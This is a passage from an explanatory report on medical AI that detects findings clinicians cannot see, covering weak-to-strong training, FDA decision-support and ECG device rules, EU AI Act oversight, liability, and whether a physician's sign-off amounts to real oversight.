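The prostate study by Bhattacharya and colleagues has nearly the same design, with radiologists as the teachers. The student network's AUC was 0.87 and the ceiling was about 0.91, but the radiologists' own AUC on the same test is missing. If it were 0.80, the network would have recovered 0.07 / 0.11, or 64%, of the gap between the radiologists and the ceiling. If it were 0.85, the share would be 33%.

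A student network can surpass its teacher, as the chess network did when it outplayed the players it learned from. This is more likely if the student already represents the subject well, and developers can encourage it by adding a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers. In medicine, though, a network that relies on a shortcut may be confident and wrong, and the extra term would then strengthen the shortcut.

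Theoretical work suggests that the teacher's errors limit what this training can achieve. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the student's performance depends on the teacher's accuracy and calibration, and that the student can copy the teacher's mistakes if it is trained for too long. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) finds that training on systematically biased labels does not in general lead to the right answer, even when they are combined with other biased data.

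Labels from specialists who cannot see a sign are biased in this way. *DC-W2S* (2026) applies weak-to-strong training to reasoning about biology and tries to select the most useful of the imperfect labels. This selection could remove careless mistakes, but not an error that every specialist makes.

In medicine, tests and later outcomes can often supply the labels instead of specialists. Researchers planning for more capable AI cannot count on having such labels. A few hundred of them are also enough to measure how much worse a model performs because it learned from specialists. Weak-to-strong training is more likely to be useful where no such test exists, for instance in choosing between treatments for a patient, since nobody can observe how the same patient would have fared on the others.

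## What regulators require when a clinician cannot check the finding

In the United States, whether a regulator has to review a program can depend on whether clinicians can check its reasoning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software if professionals can review the basis for its recommendations themselves.

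### Four conditions for an exemption

A program has to meet four conditions to fall outside device regulation. The FDA explains how it interprets them in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. The document isn't legally binding, but it describes which products the agency intends to regulate. The examples in the table come from it.

| The software must | Meets the condition | Fails the condition |
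|---|---|---|
| Not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a medical instrument | Works from a radiologist's written report | Measures a nodule on a CT scan |
| Display or analyse medical information | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses the readings of a continuous glucose monitor |
| Support or offer recommendations to a professional | Lists treatments in order of priority | Issues a treatment directive |
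| Let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation | Shows how the patient's details match a published guideline | Does not disclose which details it used |

The condition about images and signals excludes almost every program in the studies of unseen findings. X-rays, retinal photographs and tissue slides are medical images, and the FDA counts an ECG waveform as a pattern. A developer cannot avoid the exclusion by adding a good explanation of the program's output. The FDA also treats a file of genetic variants as a pattern, so a commercial version of the language model that proposed diagnoses for children with rare diseases would probably be a device, even though specialists could read its evidence.

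Exempt software might still indirectly use a finding that the doctor cannot see. The FDA generally accepts the results of a legally marketed device as medical information, provided people use the device as its label directs. A regulated program could flag a weak heart on an ECG, and an exempt program could combine that flag with the patient's age and symptoms to list possible next steps. The doctor could check how the exempt program used the flag, but not whether the flag was right.

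### What counts as reviewing the basis

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by naming the software's inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The description should cover the patients in the data and the results of validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Much of this information concerns the software's past performance rather than the doctor's current case.

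A summary of past performance does not satisfy the review condition, however. The FDA gives the example of a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's report and the patient's records. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and discloses a summary of its performance. The FDA would still regulate it, because the developer tells the doctor too little about the inputs and the makeup of the data, and nothing about the key variables behind each recommendation. The developer of an ECG model could publish the inputs and the makeup of the data, but may not know which features of the recording mattered. Such a model would probably fail the review condition even if Congress dropped the condition about images and signals.

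The FDA also says that software for urgent decisions cannot meet the review condition, because clinicians have too little time for review and automation bias increases. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that the agency supports this with a single 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. In the Senate HELP Committee's *Letter to FDA on clinical decision support* (2024), a senator had already asked the FDA what evidence it had reviewed. Experiments with mammograms and chest X-rays have shown that clinicians often accept wrong advice, but the experiments did not compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones.

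### What changed in 2026

The main change concerns software that gives only one recommendation. The FDA's 2022 guidance required a list of options, but the agency now says it will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA has not changed its reading of the law, so such software is still a device, although Cooley describes it as exempt.

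The FDA has also broadened what counts as "medical information about a patient", which could affect machine-found signs. In 2022, it limited the term to what clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients. Mondaq's *A Busy Day In The (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains that the FDA now also accepts other information if well-understood and accepted sources support its relevance. If medical guidelines came to recognise direct contact between a colon tumour and fat as a sign of higher risk, a program that used a pathologist's written report of that contact, without analysing the slide, might qualify for the exemption. A program that found the contact in the image would still be a device.

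The revision otherwise changes little for AI. Covington calls it silent on the subject, although it mentions AI techniques among the methods a developer might describe, without setting separate rules for them. *Drawing The Device Line* (Mondaq, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the FDA asked the public for evidence on how exempt software affects patient safety, including whether it causes alert fatigue.

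### An ECG test on its way to the clinic

Tests for a weak heart show how a finding that clinicians cannot see can pass through device regulation. The first product of this general type, Viz HCM, looks for signs of a disease that thickens the heart muscle. Since nothing similar was on the market, the FDA reviewed it through the De Novo process, which also sets conditions for later devices of the same kind. The FDA placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes. *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions* (Blankenship, 2026) reports that the classification has applied since 3 August 2023, although the FDA published its formal order only in September 2026.

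Innolitics' *Cardiovascular Machine Learning-Based Notification Software* defines this category as software that uses routine measurements to suggest that a patient may have a specific heart condition. The result is a basis for further testing, not a diagnosis. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review and publishes digests of the agency's files. The FDA identified a risk that false results could lead to wrong treatment, and it requires performance testing and labelling to control that risk.

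Later products can use a shorter route, called 510(k), by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Anumana took this route with a program that detects low ejection fraction, meaning the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. The FDA received the application on 5 September 2023, cleared the program 23 days later, and cleared a revised version in July 2025.

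Innolitics' *Low Ejection Fraction AI-ECG Algorithm* describes a program that Anumana developed with data from 93,722 Mayo Clinic patients. The training labels came from echocardiograms made within two weeks of the ECG, and an ejection fraction of 40% or less counted as low. Innolitics' *Tempus ECG-Low EF* describes a competing product, which its developer tested on more than 15,000 ECGs from four American sites.

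| | Target | Anumana, 2023 | Tempus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 80% | 84.5% | 86% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 83.6% | 83% |

In Anumana's test, 30.5% of flagged patients had a weak heart. Together with the sensitivity and specificity, this implies that about 8% of all the patients tested had one. If only 2% had a weak heart, about 9.5% of flagged patients would have one. The lower figure may be closer to what a family doctor would see, because doctors often already suspect heart trouble in patients who have an echocardiogram within two weeks of an ECG. EAGLE's results don't show which figure is more realistic, because that trial counted an ejection fraction of up to 50% as low.

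The program reads at least ten seconds of a standard ECG and returns yes or no. After a yes, the natural next step is an echocardiogram, the test that supplied the training labels. In its *De Novo Summary (DEN230003)* for Viz HCM, the FDA warns doctors not to use the result in place of a full patient evaluation. The warning also matters after a negative result, because the Anumana program missed 15.5% of the weak hearts in its test.

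The clinician therefore doesn't have to see the sign. The developer shows how accurate the program is across many patients, and a second test can check the finding in an individual patient. But clearance doesn't require anyone to order the second test, and half of the flagged patients in EAGLE never had it.

### Updates and problems after sale

A developer normally needs a new clearance for any significant change to a cleared model. It can avoid this with a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA approves in advance. Hodson (2026), in *Heartvue.ai, Innolitics Achieve FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Cardiac MRI Analysis Platform*, describes such a plan for heart scans, which lets the company improve its models within set limits without a new application each time. Innolitics also lists a plan for Anumana's 2023 product.

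The FDA's *De Novo Summary (DEN220063)* gives an example of the checks a plan for software updates can require. The developer tests the updated software on expert-labeled data it did not use for training, and the results have to meet targets set in advance. Expert labels would not work for a finding that experts cannot see, so the developer would need to test an updated ECG model against new echocardiograms or other independent results.

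An update also makes a clinician's experience out of date. Suppose the plan for an ECG test required only that sensitivity and specificity stay above 80%. An updated version that scored 81% on both would pass, even though it would miss 19% of weak hearts instead of the old version's 15.5%. Doctors would see no difference in the recordings, and the hospital's follow-up results would apply to the old version.

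After a device goes on sale, American manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries it may have caused, and malfunctions that could cause them. This system works poorly for findings that doctors can't see themselves. If a program misses a weak heart on an ECG that looks normal to everyone, the doctor has no reason to suspect the software when the patient falls ill a year later.

The FDA published draft guidance in January 2025 on managing AI devices throughout their use. It was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

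In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). It also acknowledges that some users may be unable to spot a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a proposal to evaluate these products somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, first testing for knowledge and safe behaviour, then gathering evidence from realistic use. That evidence could come from running the product in shadow mode. If the FDA accepts weaker evidence before sale, confirming the findings afterwards will matter more.

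### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act deals directly with human oversight. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally needs such an assessment, so most programs that read scans or ECGs would count as high-risk.

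Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Hospitals that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

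These duties add to the clinical evidence that European device law already requires, and manufacturers can cover both in a single assessment. In 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices.

Article 14 does not expressly require the overseer to be able to tell whether each output is right. A cardiologist who knows an ECG program's error rates, and which kinds of patients it does badly on, could arguably satisfy the duty to understand it. The power to disregard a flag is harder to use well, because the cardiologist cannot tell which flags are right. Among 1,000 patients like those in Anumana's test, the program would flag about 217, of whom 66 would have a weak heart. If doctors wary of automation bias dismissed half the flags at random, they would avoid about 109 scans but leave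 33 weak hearts unconfirmed.

### Who may be liable

When an AI finding contributes to harm, the patient may have a claim against the clinician, the hospital or the manufacturer. In an American malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the clinician failed to act as a reasonably careful colleague would have, and that this failure caused the harm.

Suppose a doctor ignores a correct ECG flag, and the patient is admitted to hospital with heart failure a year later. The patient's lawyer could point to the alert in the records and to the program's intended use as a prompt for further testing. Arguing that the ECG looked normal would be a weak defence, because the program is meant to find weak hearts that doctors can't see in an ECG. A stronger defence might be that there was a medical reason not to order the scan, or that many careful colleagues would also have decided against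 it. The patient would still have to show that earlier treatment would probably have prevented the heart failure.

If the flag is false, the doctor's legal risk depends mainly on how they act on it. An unnecessary echocardiogram rarely causes an injury that a patient could sue over. A doctor who prescribed heart drugs based on the flag alone would be treating it as a diagnosis, contrary to the product's intended use. Fear of lawsuits may therefore push doctors to scan every flagged patient, which could be sensible for an ultrasound but not for a test that can injure patients. It is harder to say what a careful colleague would do about a pancreatic cancer flag, because the profession has not agreed on a next step.

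A hospital might be liable if it installed the program badly or did not train its staff, and a manufacturer if the product was defective or its warnings were inadequate. A defect is hard to prove when nobody can say what the model responded to. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that one is likely.

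### Is the oversight only formal?

Soon after Congress created the exemption, Evans and Ossorio (2018), in *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures*, asked whether such software could explain its recommendations in terms a doctor can understand. If it can't, a doctor's approval may mean very little, because a cardiologist who signs off an ECG flag without being able to see the sign adds no information about whether the flag is right. The signature may also do harm, because patients and managers will assume someone has checked the finding, and the doctor may be blamed for an error they could not have caught.

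A doctor can, however, judge many things besides the flag, including how likely the disease was to begin with. In Anumana's test, a positive result was 5.2 times as common in patients with a weak heart as in those without (84.5% against 16.4%), so it multiplies the odds of disease by 5.2. A negative result multiplies them by 0.19.

| Doctor's estimate before the result | After a positive result | After a negative result |
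|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 30% | 69% | 7% |

A breathless patient with a negative result may still need a scan more than a healthy one with a positive result. The doctor may also know that a patient had a normal echocardiogram last week, or is dying of something else and does not want more tests.

Sceptics can reply that doctors are not especially good at this. The table assumes that the program is equally accurate for every kind of patient and that the doctor's estimate rests on separate evidence. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment handled overlapping evidence badly. A program that received the patient's symptoms could do the arithmetic itself, but it could not determine how much the patient minds another test, and someone would still have to notice facts missing from the records.

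The two sides are partly talking about different jobs, since a doctor who can't vouch for the finding can still decide what to do about it. A hospital could make its managers responsible for measuring how often flags prove right and for checking some unflagged patients. The doctor would either order the second test or record a reason for declining it, as clinicians in EAGLE were asked to do.

This works for ECGs because an echocardiogram is safe and usually gives a clear answer. A doctor with a REDMOD flag and a normal-looking pancreas can still ask about new diabetes or weight loss, and discuss how much more testing the patient would accept. But there is no standard second test to confirm or rule out the finding, so the doctor has to rely much more on an error rate measured on only 63 scans of people who later developed the cancer.
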